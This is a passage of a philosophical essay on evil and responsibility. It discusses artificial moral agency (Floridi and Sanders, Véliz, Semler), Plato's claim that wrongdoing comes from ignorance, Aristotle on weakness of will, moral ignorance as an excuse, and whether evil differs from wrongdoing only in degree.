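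A bad upbringing can also damage someone without teaching him that cruelty is right. The philosopher Gary Watson discusses the real case of Robert Alton Harris. Harris's family remembered him as an affectionate, good-hearted boy and said that an abusive mother and harsh treatment in corrections facilities turned him into a malicious, cold-blooded murderer. Watson draws on P. F. Strawson's view that people are responsible only if they are appropriate targets of attitudes such as resentment. On this view, someone who wants to excuse Harris because of this history has to explain why there would be no point in resenting what he did.

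Harris's story makes it natural to pity him as a boy, but we can do that and still condemn him as a man. The abuse may explain why he became so callous, but that does not show that he could no longer understand why murder is wrong. Nobody chooses his upbringing, and some people conclude that nobody is responsible for crimes that result from it. That argument would apply equally to people with happy childhoods, since they didn't choose theirs either.

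The agency condition should therefore require that agents be able to understand moral reasons and act on them, whether or not they use that ability at the time. The babysitter, Colin and the SS bureaucrat meet this condition, but the cat and the three-year-old do not.

### Artificial evil

Philosophers of technology have asked whether something without a mind could do evil. In *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2001) begin with harms that seem to be neither moral nor natural evils. In one example, an innocent person dies because traffic delays an ambulance. In another, a computer monitor restarts during an operation because its software conflicts with another program, which puts the patient at greater risk.

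They classify agents as natural or artificial, and as autonomous or not. An autonomous agent, in their sense, has some control over its own states, senses its surroundings and pursues its own goals without direct intervention from others. People and animals are natural and autonomous, while floods are natural but not autonomous. Robots and computer viruses are artificial and autonomous, while traffic and pollution are artificial but not autonomous. Artificial evil is any evil that an artificial agent produces.

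Floridi and Sanders conclude that there can be evil actions for which nobody is to blame. One objection is that people make artificial agents, so artificial evil is just moral evil done indirectly. Floridi and Sanders accept this for pollution, because it depends directly on what people do, but reject it for autonomous programs. They compare the makers of these programs to parents, who may share some of the blame for what their child does but normally aren't held responsible for the child's wrongs. They also give the example of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, whose programmers could not explain in chess terms how it played.

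But parents usually escape blame because their child grows up to answer for himself, and on this account a program never does. Floridi and Sanders also compare artificial agents to pets, which can do harm but have too little intelligence and freedom to be responsible for it. People instead blame an owner who lets a savage dog loose in a playground. Similarly, a company that sells a medical monitor knowing that it may fail during surgery has accepted a grave risk to patients. If nobody could have foreseen the failure, the patient's death is a terrible accident, like the shooting of a man who nobody knew was hiding in the bushes.

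Accidents are evil only in the broad sense. Floridi and Sanders define evil very broadly, counting an action as evil if it damages or could damage something severely and unnecessarily, even if that thing cannot feel. They therefore write "damage" rather than "harm", and argue that software and data can be victims of evil. McGinn, by contrast, thinks there are evil agents but no evil events, and that talk of "natural evil" is left over from a time when people believed that someone must have willed everything that happens. He is right about evil in the narrow sense. The patient's family may call the death evil, but if nobody could have prevented it, they have no one to condemn.

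In a later paper, *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders go further and argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. They require an agent to be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it changes its state). For example, a hospital pump might meet these criteria by giving more of a drug when a patient's blood pressure falls, giving a further dose every four hours, and revising its dosing rules as it gathers data about the patient.

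Whether the pump meets the criteria depends on what Floridi and Sanders call the level of abstraction, the set of features someone chooses to observe. A nurse who observes only the doses sees a machine that changes its own rules, while an engineer who reads the code may see one that follows a fixed rule for learning. Floridi and Sanders then define morality as a threshold on the observed features, such as a maximum safe dose. An agent is morally evil if any of its actions violates the threshold, and morally good otherwise.

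A standard like this could help a hospital decide which pumps to switch off, and it avoids hard questions about machine minds. But it cannot be an account of evil in the narrow sense, because it would make a nurse who once miscalculated a dose as evil as one who poisoned her patients. The three criteria are also too broad. The human immune system is interactive because it responds to germs, autonomous because it changes without outside stimulus, and adaptable because it learns to recognise new threats. It sometimes attacks the body's own joints and causes years of pain, but nobody thinks it is a moral agent, let alone an evil one.

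### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one but has no experiences. It cries at sad films without feeling sad. Véliz imagines moral zombies, which give to charity, betray their friends and hurt people exactly as humans do, but never feel guilt, empathy or pain. She thinks algorithms already resemble them in some respects, because they feel nothing when they help decide who gets a job or goes to prison.

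She argues that a moral agent must be sentient, meaning at least able to feel pleasure and pain, and that algorithms are not. She admits that she cannot prove algorithms feel nothing, but says she cannot prove it of rocks either. The more controversial premise is that moral agents must be sentient.

Véliz supports this claim by asking what it takes to act for a reason. Suppose a robot sees a woman struggling with her shopping and carries it for her. Véliz thinks the woman's aching arms only trigger an instruction and are not the robot's reason for helping, because the robot has no desires and no idea what aching arms feel like. When people consider hurting someone, they imagine the pain and flinch, an ability Véliz calls an "internal moral lab". A machine that feels nothing could only have values as items on a list with numbers attached.

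She also thinks programmed rules are poor substitutes for moral reasons. A programmer might tell a machine not to make people cry, as a rough way of telling it not to hurt them. The machine would then refuse to vaccinate children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but eventually the machine will face a case that no exception covers.

This is a fair criticism of many programs, including one Véliz describes that finds vulnerable people and shows them advertisements for worthless college degrees. That program cannot consider whether it should prey on the poor. But her claim that people can only reprogram an algorithm, not persuade it with reasons, is out of date. Chatbots now often change their answers when users argue with them, although this alone does not prove that they understand the arguments. The criticism also does not apply to a true moral zombie, which behaves exactly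 like a human being and so would handle new cases equally well.

Véliz rejects Floridi and Sanders's separation of moral agency from responsibility. In a passage she quotes from their 2004 paper, they say that an agent is "accountable" for a good or evil action if it is the source of that action, and "responsible" only if it also has the right intentional states. Véliz replies that identifying someone as a moral agent is the same as treating her as answerable for what she does. She also fears that calling algorithms moral agents would let the people who design and sell them escape blame, and she thinks punishing a robot would be only for show.

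Her reply about answerability is convincing, but her worry about blame has no bearing on whether algorithms are moral agents. A killer's moral agency does not reduce the guilt of the gangster who hired him. If a machine ever became a moral agent, its makers could still be responsible for building and releasing it.

Semler replies to Véliz that the beliefs and desires involved in moral agency need not feel like anything. A traveller who packs her passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, even if the thought never crosses her mind. A teacher can want a marker to write on the board without that desire feeling like anything. A machine without experiences could therefore believe that helping a stranger is right, want to do what is right, and help him for that reason.

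Moral understanding is harder to separate from experience. Semler uses the philosopher Alison Hills's account, which says that someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow an explanation of why, give one in her own words and draw the right conclusion in similar cases. None of these abilities obviously requires feeling. People also understand many harms they have never felt. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why a refugee's situation matters morally, and people can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although no human knows what an octopus's pain is like.

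Véliz can answer these examples, because she never claimed that people must have felt every kind of pain. She thinks one has to have felt some pain to understand what pain is. A woman who has never given birth can sympathise with another in labour because she has been hurt in other ways. Semler admits that everyone in her examples has felt some pain, and that no known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her argument is partly speculative. But she thinks her opponents must now explain what having felt pain adds to moral understanding. A zombie that had hurt someone could say why that was wrong and offer compensation, and it would know that people in pain desperately want the pain to stop.

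Feeling may add motivation, but internalists about moral belief require only that a person who thinks an act is wrong be somewhat inclined to avoid it. Semler argues that a being without consciousness could have desires that incline it in that way. If so, a machine that felt nothing but reliably gave weight to human suffering might understand wrongness better than a psychopath who feels pain but gives other people's suffering no weight. Semler accepts that this will not persuade those who defend theories of responsibility in which emotions are central.

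Suppose a zombie takes Brian's place as a prison guard. It leaves a prisoner in a freezing cell overnight, although it knows he will suffer, can explain why this is wrong and could easily open the door. Anyone who holds Brian responsible despite his lack of empathy needs a reason to excuse the zombie. Véliz could say that Brian has been cold himself, so he knows what he is doing to the prisoner in a way the zombie does not. That difference is real, but it seems too small to make Brian an evildoer and the zombie blameless.

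## Plato's claim that wrongdoing comes from ignorance

Brian, the guard who leaves a prisoner in a freezing cell overnight, seems to know that he is doing wrong. Plato, writing in the fourth century BC, would have doubted this. In several of his dialogues, his teacher Socrates, the main speaker, argues that nobody does wrong willingly because everyone who does wrong is making a mistake. If that is true, every evildoer is ignorant of something important, and it is harder to explain why evildoers deserve condemnation and not just instruction.

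The view combines two claims, which philosophers call the Socratic paradoxes. The prudential paradox is that nobody knowingly chooses what is worse for himself, and the moral paradox is that nobody knowingly does injustice. A man who drinks himself ill seems to disprove the prudential paradox. A nephew who poisons his rich aunt seems to disprove only the moral one, since the murder may serve his own interests.

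Plato connects them with the premise that injustice harms the person who does it:

1. Nobody knowingly chooses what is worse for himself.
2. Doing injustice is always worse for the person who does it than refraining.
3. So anyone who does injustice is ignorant either that his act is unjust or that injustice is worse for him.

This conclusion is weaker than the moral paradox. The nephew could know that the murder is unjust and be wrong only about what injustice will do to him. To show that nobody knowingly does injustice, Plato would also have to show that anyone who really knows what injustice is knows that it harms the person who does it.

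### Desiring bad things

In Plato's *Meno*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1924, a young aristocrat called Meno says that some people desire bad things while knowing that they are bad. Socrates talks him out of it in a few lines:

1. Someone who desires a bad thing either thinks it is good or knows it is bad.
2. If he thinks it is good, he really desires something good.
3. If he knows it is bad, he knows that getting it will harm him.
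4. Harm makes people miserable.
5. Nobody wants to be miserable.
6. So nobody desires a bad thing while knowing that it is bad.

A smoker is a counterexample. She knows that cigarettes are damaging her lungs and doesn't want damaged lungs, but she still wants a cigarette. People can want something without wanting its effects. Socrates might reply that she can't think the cigarette is worth the damage, but he would need another argument to show that she won't smoke it anyway.

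Even if the argument worked, we would learn little about evil from it. Early on, Socrates asks whether desiring a thing means wanting to possess it, and Meno agrees. But plenty of people want bad things for their enemies, even if perhaps nobody wants them for himself. A torturer wants his victim, not himself, to have the pain, and he can know exactly how bad it will be for her.

### Being overcome by pleasure

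In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates considers why people seem to act against their better judgment. Most of them say that they knew what was best but that pleasure, fear or love overcame them. They think of knowledge, Socrates complains, as a slave that anything else can drag about. His reply relies on hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself and pain the only thing bad in itself:

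1. A pleasant act is bad only if it leads to more pain than pleasure.
2. Suppose that a man does something he knows is bad because pleasure overcomes him.
3. Since pleasure is the same thing as good, we can also say that good overcomes him.
4. The good he gets must be smaller than the bad, or he would not have made a mistake.
5. So he takes a greater evil in exchange for a smaller good.
6. Nobody who sees the amounts correctly would do that.
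7. So he does not see them correctly, and what people call being overcome by pleasure is really ignorance.

Socrates explains the error by comparing it with eyesight. Things look bigger when they are near, and so do pleasures and pains. Suppose that one more drink at midnight would give a party guest 4 units of pleasure, and that the hangover at eight the next morning would cause 10 units of pain. The pain would outweigh the pleasure by 6 units. Suppose also that pleasures and pains look a third of their size from eight hours away, a quarter from twelve hours and a sixth from twenty. At noon, the drink looks like 1 unit and the hangover like about 1.7, so the guest resolves not to have it. At midnight, the drink looks like 4 units and the hangover like about 3.3, so he drinks it, although the actual pleasure and pain at stake are the same as they were at noon.

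Socrates thinks that an "art of measurement" would save people from such mistakes by making the false appearance powerless. This explains many bad decisions well, but probably not all of them. A straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight. Likewise, the guest may sincerely tell his wife at midnight that the hangover will far outweigh the pleasure of the drink, and drink anyway. Socrates assumes that people always do what they judge to be best, which his opponents deny. He makes their explanation sound silly by replacing "pleasure" with "good", but they only mean that a man can want a pleasure more strongly than he thinks it deserves.

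Plato then has Socrates apply the theory to cowards, who run away from battle because they don't know what is really worth fearing. But the coward and the guest both misjudge what is best for themselves, while the nephew might weigh his own pleasures and pains correctly. If nobody catches him, he gets decades of comfort after ten unpleasant minutes, and his aunt suffers most of the pain.

### Whether injustice harms the unjust

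Plato argues that the nephew has made a mistake too in Plato's *Gorgias*. Polus, a young teacher of rhetoric, envies tyrants because they can kill, banish or rob anyone they like. Socrates replies that tyrants have hardly any power, because they do what they think best but not what they want. Plato gives him this argument:

1. When people do something as a means to an end, they want the end and not the means. A patient who takes painful medicine wants health, and a merchant who risks a sea voyage wants wealth.
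2. A tyrant kills people as a means, because he thinks he will be better off.
3. If the killing actually makes him worse off, it does not get him what he wants.
4. In that case, he has done what he thought best without doing what he wanted.

The argument shows only that a tyrant can be mistaken about his interests. Polus thinks successful tyrants are not mistaken, and offers Archelaus, king of Macedonia, as proof. Archelaus got his uncle and cousin drunk, carried them off at night and murdered them. Then he drowned his seven-year-old brother, the rightful heir, in a well, and told the boy's mother that he had fallen in while chasing a goose.

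As the editor of an online excerpt from Plato's *Gorgias* notes, "evil" in this dialogue means harm to the agent. Polus already accepts that Archelaus acted unjustly, so Socrates has to show that the murders were bad for Archelaus himself. He starts from Polus's admission that doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it:

1. Doing injustice is more shameful than suffering it.
2. If one thing is more shameful than another, it must be more painful, more harmful or both.
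3. Doing injustice is not more painful than suffering it.
4. So doing injustice is more harmful.
5. So nobody would choose to do injustice rather than suffer it.

Drowning a child may be shameful because it harms the child and everyone who depends on the law, but it doesn't follow that the act harms the person who commits it. The classicist Gregory Vlastos raised this problem in *Was Polus Refuted?* (1967). Socrates's own examples support him, since he says that a beautiful body can please the people who look at it, not just the person who has it.

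Callicles, who speaks next, thinks Polus should never have made the admission. He says that doing injustice is shameful only by convention, because weak people made the laws to frighten stronger ones. He claims that suffering injustice is by nature both worse and more shameful. Callicles is wrong to infer from the behaviour of animals and conquerors that the strong have a right to take what they want. But Socrates needs more than Polus's sense of shame to persuade someone who doesn't share it.

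Socrates also compares injustice to a disease of the soul and punishment to its cure. He says a criminal who avoids trial is like a patient who stays ill out of a childish fear of surgery. He accepts the strange consequence that someone who wanted to harm an enemy would help him escape punishment and keep any gold he had stolen. If that were right, the drowned boy's mother should have hoped, out of hatred, that Archelaus would live to old age and never be tried.

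Injustice sometimes damages unjust people in ways they would recognise. A murderer may be unable to trust anyone, and in Book IX of the *Republic* Plato later describes a tyrant who lives in constant fear. But these effects depend on luck and temperament. Archelaus held his throne for fourteen years and entertained the playwright Euripides at his court. Socrates could insist that an unjust soul is terrible to have even if its owner enjoys life, but he would then no longer be appealing to anything Archelaus already wants. He would also be explaining why the murder is wrong by its effect on the murderer, which is odd because the main reason not to drown a boy is the harm to the boy.

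Later in the dialogue, Plato has Socrates state the moral paradox that no one does wrong because he wishes to, and that all wrongdoers act against their will. At most, his arguments show that a wrongdoer who hopes to benefit from injustice does not benefit. Archelaus knew he was committing murder, even if he was ignorant of what makes a life go well.

### How Plato changed his view

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates tells the story of Leontius, who notices corpses lying by a place of execution. He wants to look at them and is disgusted with himself for wanting to. He covers his eyes for a while, then gives in, runs up to the bodies and tells his eyes, "Look, ye wretches, take your fill of the fair sight."

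Socrates uses the story to argue that the soul has three parts. The same thing cannot do opposite things in the same respect at the same time, so if a thirsty man both wants to drink and holds himself back, one part of him (appetite) must want the drink and another (reason) must resist it. Leontius's anger at his own appetite belongs to a third part, spirit, which includes pride and indignation.

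Leontius looks even though he thinks he shouldn't, so he has not mismeasured anything. Plato may still have believed that full knowledge always prevails, since he thought that only a few philosophers attain it, after decades of training. Perhaps Leontius had only a correct opinion. But then ignorance in the ordinary sense doesn't explain most human wrongdoing, because ordinary people with correct opinions can do what they believe is wrong.

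Plato's *Timaeus*, a dialogue mostly about the universe and the human body, gives other causes of wrongdoing. Its main speaker, Timaeus, says that no one is voluntarily wicked, and that a bad condition of the body and a poor upbringing make people so. In his view, an excess of seed in the marrow drives some men mad with desire, and bitter fluids trapped in the body make others bad-tempered, rash or cowardly. He adds that bad government and bad public speeches make people's wickedness worse. He concludes that parents deserve more blame than their children, but that everyone must still try to escape wickedness through study and good habits.

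The physiology is plainly wrong. The appeal to upbringing resembles the excuses made for the dictator's son JoJo and the murderer Robert Alton Harris, and has the same weakness, because parents could blame their own parents.

Plato returned to the subject in the *Laws*, his last dialogue. In Book IX, a speaker called the Athenian still believes that all unjust people are unjust unwillingly, but he is drafting a criminal code and can't treat every offence alike. So he distinguishes injury from injustice. A man who hurts someone by accident has done an injury and owes compensation, but he has not committed an injustice, not even an involuntary one. The Athenian defines injustice as a condition of the soul in which anger, fear, pleasure, envy or desire rules, and says the law should try to cure it, or execute those it cannot cure.

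The Athenian lists three causes of wrongdoing: passion (which includes anger and fear), pleasure, and ignorance. He remarks that people talk about mastering their anger or giving in to it, but nobody talks about mastering ignorance. He divides ignorance into two kinds. Simple ignorance is not knowing something, and it causes minor offences. Double ignorance is not knowing something while being sure that one knows it. It causes great and brutal crimes in powerful people, but only the faults of children and the very old in weak people.

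Double ignorance explains political atrocities better than anything in the *Protagoras*. An SS bureaucrat who is certain that deporting Jews is his duty will not look for his mistake, and he has the power to act on it. Double ignorance does not fit Major Trapp, who wept while he gave orders for a massacre and so hardly seemed certain that he was right.

Plato's *Laws* has an even broader idea of ignorance earlier, in Book III, where the Athenian says that the greatest ignorance is to hate what one judges to be good and love what one judges to be evil and unjust. This would make Leontius ignorant, even though he judged correctly. If a conflict between feelings and judgment counts as ignorance, Plato can still say that wrongdoing comes from ignorance, but he no longer means that wrongdoers fail to know something.

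### Aristotle on weakness and excuses

Plato's student Aristotle gave the most influential ancient reply in his *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that Socrates's view plainly conflicts with what we observe. People do act against their own judgment of what is best, which is called akrasia.

Aristotle's explanation still partly supports Socrates. He points out that someone can have knowledge without using it, as a sleeping geometer does. A man on a diet may know that sweet things are bad for him and see a cake on the table, but his appetite keeps him from connecting the two thoughts. Even if he says aloud that he shouldn't eat it, he may be like a drunk reciting verses by the philosopher Empedocles without understanding them. Aristotle therefore agrees with Socrates that passion does not overpower knowledge in the full sense.

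Some dieters must fail to understand what they are saying when they say they shouldn't eat cake, but others seem to understand perfectly well. A man can count the calories, imagine his doctor's disapproval, and still eat the cake slowly. If we insist that he didn't understand merely because he ate it, then nothing could count as a counterexample to Plato's claim.

Aristotle also compares the akratic person with the self-indulgent one, who chases every pleasure because he thinks he should. The akratic person regrets what he did and can improve, but the self-indulgent person has no regrets, and Aristotle considers him worse. Socrates thinks ignorance of the good makes wrongdoing less willing, but Aristotle thinks a person with corrupt principles is worse than one who fails to live up to good principles.

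This explains why Aristotle accepts some kinds of ignorance as excuses and rejects others. A man who gives his friend a drink to save the friend's life, not knowing it will kill him, acts involuntarily if he regrets it. So does a soldier who mistakes his son for an enemy. Both are ignorant of particular facts. Aristotle says that every wicked man is ignorant of what he ought to do, but that this ignorance makes him wicked and does not excuse him.

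Aristotle also doesn't excuse people because their characters are now fixed. Someone who has made himself ill by ignoring his doctors cannot become well just by wishing, but he could have avoided the illness, just as a man who has thrown a stone could have kept hold of it. Aristotle approves of laws that double the penalty for crimes committed when drunk, since the offender could have stayed sober. This reply works well for adults who slowly talk themselves into cruelty, but much less well for JoJo, whose father shaped his character.

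### Evil for its own sake

Archelaus wanted a throne, and the nephew wants money. Socrates can at least say that they misjudged how good these things would be for them. People who want to do wrong because it is wrong are harder for him to explain. In *Non-Moral Evil*, Hazlett separates two sorts of wickedness: indifference to badness or suffering, and attraction to it. The cost-cutting factory owner is indifferent to the deaths he causes, while someone attracted to badness doesn't need profit as a motive.

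The most famous case comes from the *Confessions* of Augustine, the fourth-century bishop and philosopher. One night when he was sixteen, he and some friends stripped a neighbour's pear tree. He had better pears at home, and they threw most of the stolen ones to the pigs. In a passage that Hazlett quotes, Augustine writes that his soul was "seeking no profit from wickedness but only to be wicked".

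Augustine was not satisfied with this explanation, however. He says he would never have stolen the pears alone, so he must have enjoyed the company. He also suspects he was enjoying a feeble imitation of God's freedom by doing something forbidden and getting away with it. Companionship and freedom are both good, even if stealing is a poor way to get them. The story may therefore show only that even a small good can tempt a bored teenager to do wrong.

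Augustine's search for some good in the theft fits his general theory of evil. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he gave up the Manichaean belief that good and evil are rival powers and accepted the Neoplatonist view that evil is a privation, or absence, of goodness, as disease is an absence of health. It would be strange to want an absence for its own sake. The encyclopedia objects that a sadistic torturer lacks kindness but also desires his victim's suffering, and that this desire is bad in itself. The objection is strong, since a lack of empathy does not fully describe a sadist either.

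In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), Immanuel Kant argues that no human being could have a "devilish" will, one that treats opposition to the moral law as a reason for acting. He thinks human evil consists in putting self-love ahead of morality, and that it comes in three grades. He holds that everyone feels some respect for the moral law, and that a being who had lost that respect entirely would not be responsible for anything. Since evil people are responsible, they must still recognise the law they break.

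Kant gives a good reason to think that an evildoer must be able to recognise moral reasons, which the agency condition already requires. But someone can recognise a rule and still want to break it, and may even have to recognise it to want to break it. Formosa's torturer Sade feels the force of the prohibition on torture, and part of his thrill comes from defying it. Kant could reply that Sade acts from self-love because he is only seeking pleasure. But defiance pleases Sade only because he already wants to defy the prohibition. A man who didn't care about the prohibition would get no pleasure from defying it. Sade therefore seems to have at least a partly devilish will, which is no reason to think him less responsible.

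### The guise of the good

Modern philosophers have argued about a more general version of Plato's idea, called the guise of the good, which says that whatever people want, they want because they see some good in it. Elizabeth Anscombe defended a form of this thesis in *Intention* (1957). In her example, a man says he wants a saucer of mud, and we ask what for. We can understand him if he says he likes the rich river smell, but not if he insists that he wants it for no reason and sees nothing desirable about it.

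Anscombe applies this to Satan in John Milton's poem *Paradise Lost*, who says "Evil, be thou my good." She thinks it fair to ask him what is good about evil. He could answer that he keeps his liberty by refusing to submit. That answer makes him intelligible because liberty is a good of some kind, although he has chosen a terrible way to preserve it.

Michael Stocker replied in *Desiring the Bad* (1979) that philosophers who accept the thesis have neglected moods. Someone in despair may see clearly that taking a walk or calling a friend would be good, yet have no desire to do either. Angry people may want to harm someone precisely because the harm is bad for him. A furious husband who smashes the vase his wife loves because its loss will hurt her doesn't have to think that a smashed vase is good in any way.

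The husband may see some good in getting even, as a defender of the thesis will say, but he might also admit afterward that he saw no point in breaking things even while he was doing it. David Velleman, in *The Guise of the Good* (1992), argues that desiring something involves regarding it only as something to bring about, not as good. He also thinks Anscombe's account makes Satan a disappointing figure, because a Satan who can pursue evil only by finding something good in it is still a lover of the good, though a confused one.

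Stocker and Velleman seem right that people can want things in which they see no good, at least when they are angry or in despair. But even if Anscombe were right that people always see some good in what they want, this would give Plato's claim very little support, because "good" in her thesis can mean pleasant, exciting or satisfying to one's pride. Someone can enjoy a malicious joke while knowing that it is wrong. Similarly, a torturer may see this kind of good in his victim's screams and still believe that torturing her is wicked.

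### Knowing the harm without knowing the wrong

The word "knowingly" is ambiguous in debates about evil. A torturer may know that he is causing pain, that the pain is bad for his victim, that he is wrong to cause it, and that torturing people is bad for his own soul. He could know the earlier things without knowing the later ones. Socrates's arguments are mainly about the last, while the dispute over what psychopaths know is about whether they understand that hurting people is wrong.

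The intention condition requires only that the wrongdoer know about the harm, not that he know it is wrong. So even if Plato were right and every torturer misunderstood what is good, torturers would still meet the condition. A man cannot pull out someone's fingernails for an hour without knowing that it hurts. Arendt's thoughtless official also meets the condition, because he knows his trains are taking people to death camps.

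Blame is more vulnerable. In *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003) and *Skepticism about Moral Responsibility* (2004), Gideon Rosen argues that ignorance of right and wrong excuses people in the same way as ignorance of facts. One of his examples is a Hittite lord in the ancient Near East who buys and sells slaves. The lord knows that slavery makes his slaves miserable, but everyone he has ever met takes it for granted, and Rosen doubts that he can fairly be expected to have seen through it. His general argument is roughly this:

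1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame for it only if he is to blame for his ignorance.
2. He is to blame for his ignorance only if it resulted from some earlier wrong for which he is to blame, such as refusing to look into the matter.
3. If he did that earlier wrong out of ignorance too, he is to blame for it only if he is to blame for that ignorance as well.
4. So blame must begin with something he did while knowing that he should not do it.
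5. We can hardly ever be confident that someone has acted in that way.
6. So we can hardly ever be confident that anyone is to blame.

Rosen therefore makes all blame depend on akrasia, which Socrates thought was impossible. If both were right, nobody would ever be to blame for anything. Socrates is probably wrong, since the party guest can know he shouldn't have the drink and have it anyway. But Rosen's argument is still alarming, because many of the worst crimes in history involved people who believed they were doing the right thing. Such people could meet the revised definition of evil and yet deserve no blame. Most philosophers would find that combination absurd, and would have to either blame these people or stop calling them evil.

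Elizabeth Harman rejects Rosen's claim that people are to blame for their ignorance only if they earlier mismanaged their beliefs. In *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011), she argues that people are blameworthy when they fail to care enough about what matters morally, and that a false moral belief may itself be such a failure. She describes Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect the family's finances. Max may have examined his conscience as carefully as he should have. But he believes that money matters more than innocent people's lives, and Harman thinks he is to blame for that belief as well as for the killings.

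Her account explains why ignorance of fact usually excuses. Suppose a guard leaves a prisoner in a cell overnight because the control panel wrongly shows that the heating is on. He may care a great deal about the prisoner, and he would have moved him at once if he had known. Another guard knows the cell is freezing but leaves the prisoner there because he believes prisoners' suffering doesn't matter. That mistaken belief is the reason he has no concern for the prisoner.

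Harman's view is more convincing than Rosen's for cases like these, but it is too severe if it allows no exceptions. At eight, JoJo doesn't care enough about the people in his father's dungeon, but it would be cruel to blame him for that. The Hittite lord is harder to judge. He had no abolitionists to listen to, but he owned slaves and could see what happened when a trader separated a mother from her children. He is surely less to blame than someone who kept slaves in 1850, after decades of public argument about slavery, but he may still be partly to blame.

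People who care enough about others can also make moral mistakes. A doctor who cares deeply about a dying man may tell him a truth that ruins his last week, because she mistakenly believes that she must never lie. Moral ignorance like hers does seem to excuse the act, or at least to reduce the blame. It is hard to construct a similar case about torture, because a torturer can hear his victim screaming and does not need a subtle moral theory to see the objection to what he is doing.

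The inquisitor who burns a heretic comes closest to fitting Plato's claim. Suppose he is not simply obeying a command, but believes that an hour of fire will save her from an eternity of it. He is not indifferent to her suffering, and his main mistake is about what happens after death. If his belief were true, he would be more like the compassionate surgeon than like Archelaus. But surgeons have evidence that operations save lives, while he has no comparable evidence that burning saves souls, and he knows that learned people elsewhere reject his doctrine. His sincerity does little to excuse him, because he accepts a grave risk of burning a woman alive for nothing.

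## Whether evil differs from wrong in kind or in degree

With these revisions, an act is evil if the person who does it can understand moral reasons and intends or knowingly accepts serious harm without adequate justification. Many ordinary wrongs are also deliberate, unjustified and harmful, so evil may differ from them only in degree.

Imagine 145 sons, each looking after a father who is dying painfully of bone cancer. The first son tells his father that everybody is tired of waiting for him to die. The second brings the evening morphine five minutes late because he wants his father to suffer. The third brings it ten minutes late for the same reason, the fourth fifteen, and so on. The last son sits outside the bedroom for twelve hours and listens to his father scream.

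The last son is torturing his father, which is evil, while the second is being nasty. But every son who delays the morphine wants his father to suffer, and each causes only five minutes more pain than the one before. Only the amount of pain changes between the second son and the last, so their acts differ only in degree.

Suppose four fathers each spend twelve hours in agony without their tablets. The first son miscounted the tablets despite checking them twice. The second got drunk and forgot them. The third knows his father is in agony but doesn't feel like driving to the pharmacy, and the fourth enjoys the screams. The fathers suffer equally, but forgetting, however careless, is not knowingly leaving a man in pain, so the third son's act differs in kind from the second's.

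### Evil as extreme wrongdoing

Luke Russell thinks evil differs from ordinary wrongdoing only in degree. *The Relationship Between Judgments of Evil and Punishment Judgments* (Wheat and Goodwin, 2025) quotes his slogan that "evil actions are extreme culpable wrongs". In his full definition, an evil act is a wrong that does extreme harm to at least one individual, and the wrongdoer must be fully culpable for how extreme the harm is. Failed attempts such as the bomber's can also be evil.

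Russell can exclude Dave, who drove home drunk after his friend's death and killed a family, by requiring full culpability for evil. Dave is to blame for driving drunk, but it is doubtful that he is fully to blame for five deaths he never expected.

Russell mainly argues that nobody has found a motive that sets evil apart. In a passage quoted in *A Conception of Evil*, he points out that someone can shoplift out of a defiant desire to do wrong, and that this isn't evil. Greed and fear, meanwhile, can lead to massacres. Evil acts do share a connection to extreme harm, but many ordinary wrongs also cause harm.

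Many people feel that treating evil as an extreme degree of wrong leaves something out. The philosopher Daniel Haybron says that however many times we put "very" in front of "wrong", we still fall short of "evil". Calling the Holocaust "very, very wrong" does sound inadequate, but Formosa suggests that this may be because such a mild phrase is disrespectful to the victims. If so, the phrase could still be accurate.

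Todd Calder objects that if evil is just very wrong, we could say "very wrong" and do without the word "evil". But a word for the top of a scale can be useful because people have to respond differently to things there. Sailors need the word "gale", for example, even though a gale is just a very strong wind.

The requirement of extreme harm to one individual is more controversial. In a review of Russell's *Being Evil* (2020), Crofts (2022) objects that it neglects companies that do minor harm to many people for profit, giving pollution and addictive prescription drugs as examples. These examples are not decisive, because pollution and addiction kill some people, and Russell can count those deaths as extreme harm. A better example for her purpose is a fraudster who steals ten pounds from each of a million people who can easily spare it. Russell would have to say that this fraud is not evil,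 however large the total.

That verdict seems right, but it complicates the idea that evil is just a high degree of wrongness. Someone could reasonably think the fraud is a greater wrong than deliberately blinding one man, although only the blinding is evil. An act has to be wrong in a particular way to count as evil, and Russell's own definition specifies that way.

### Morton on "bad" and "evil"

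Adam Morton, in *Bad versus Evil*, argues against treating "evil" as a "moral intensifier", a word that just means "very bad" or "very wrong". One of his reasons is that doing so is dangerous. People react with disgust to the most appalling acts and to whoever did them. If evil is only a high degree of wrong, he argues, then lesser wrongs, including white lies, should seem slightly disgusting too. He also describes a vicious circle in which A finds B evil and disgusting, so A finds it easier to do something terrible to B, and B then has reason to think A is evil.

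Morton admits that the reasoning about white lies is loose and that people can resist it. Boiling water scalds, but it doesn't follow that lukewarm water scalds slightly. The vicious circle is a real danger, but people can fall into it whatever they think evil is. Someone who believes that his enemies' acts differ in kind from his own may fall into it even faster.

Morton also argues that people can do wrong in very different ways. He imagines running a famine relief project while hung over from nights of drinking and playing cards. In this example, he stores the fuel where warlords can seize it, so the planes can't deliver food and people starve. He also imagines a businessman who thinks that people owe one another only what they have agreed to, and who puts millions out of work with a machine that needs almost no human labour. A third character persuades destitute mothers to give up their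 children so that her church can bring them up in its faith, which she thinks is the only important thing in life. Years later, the mothers bitterly regret it. Morton thinks that all three act wrongly but none does evil, because none of them wants to hurt anyone.

By contrast, Morton thinks some trivial acts are slightly evil. A pupil sees a tack on a disliked teacher's chair, says nothing, and is delighted when she sits on it. An envious man persuades an editor to send a notoriously savage critic to an old rival's first major play, then chuckles over the review. Morton says these acts have the same essential features as serious evil on a smaller scale. He thinks they can be evil even though people don't usually call them that, just as snow is water even though people don't usually call it water. He concludes that one act can be more evil than another but less wrong.

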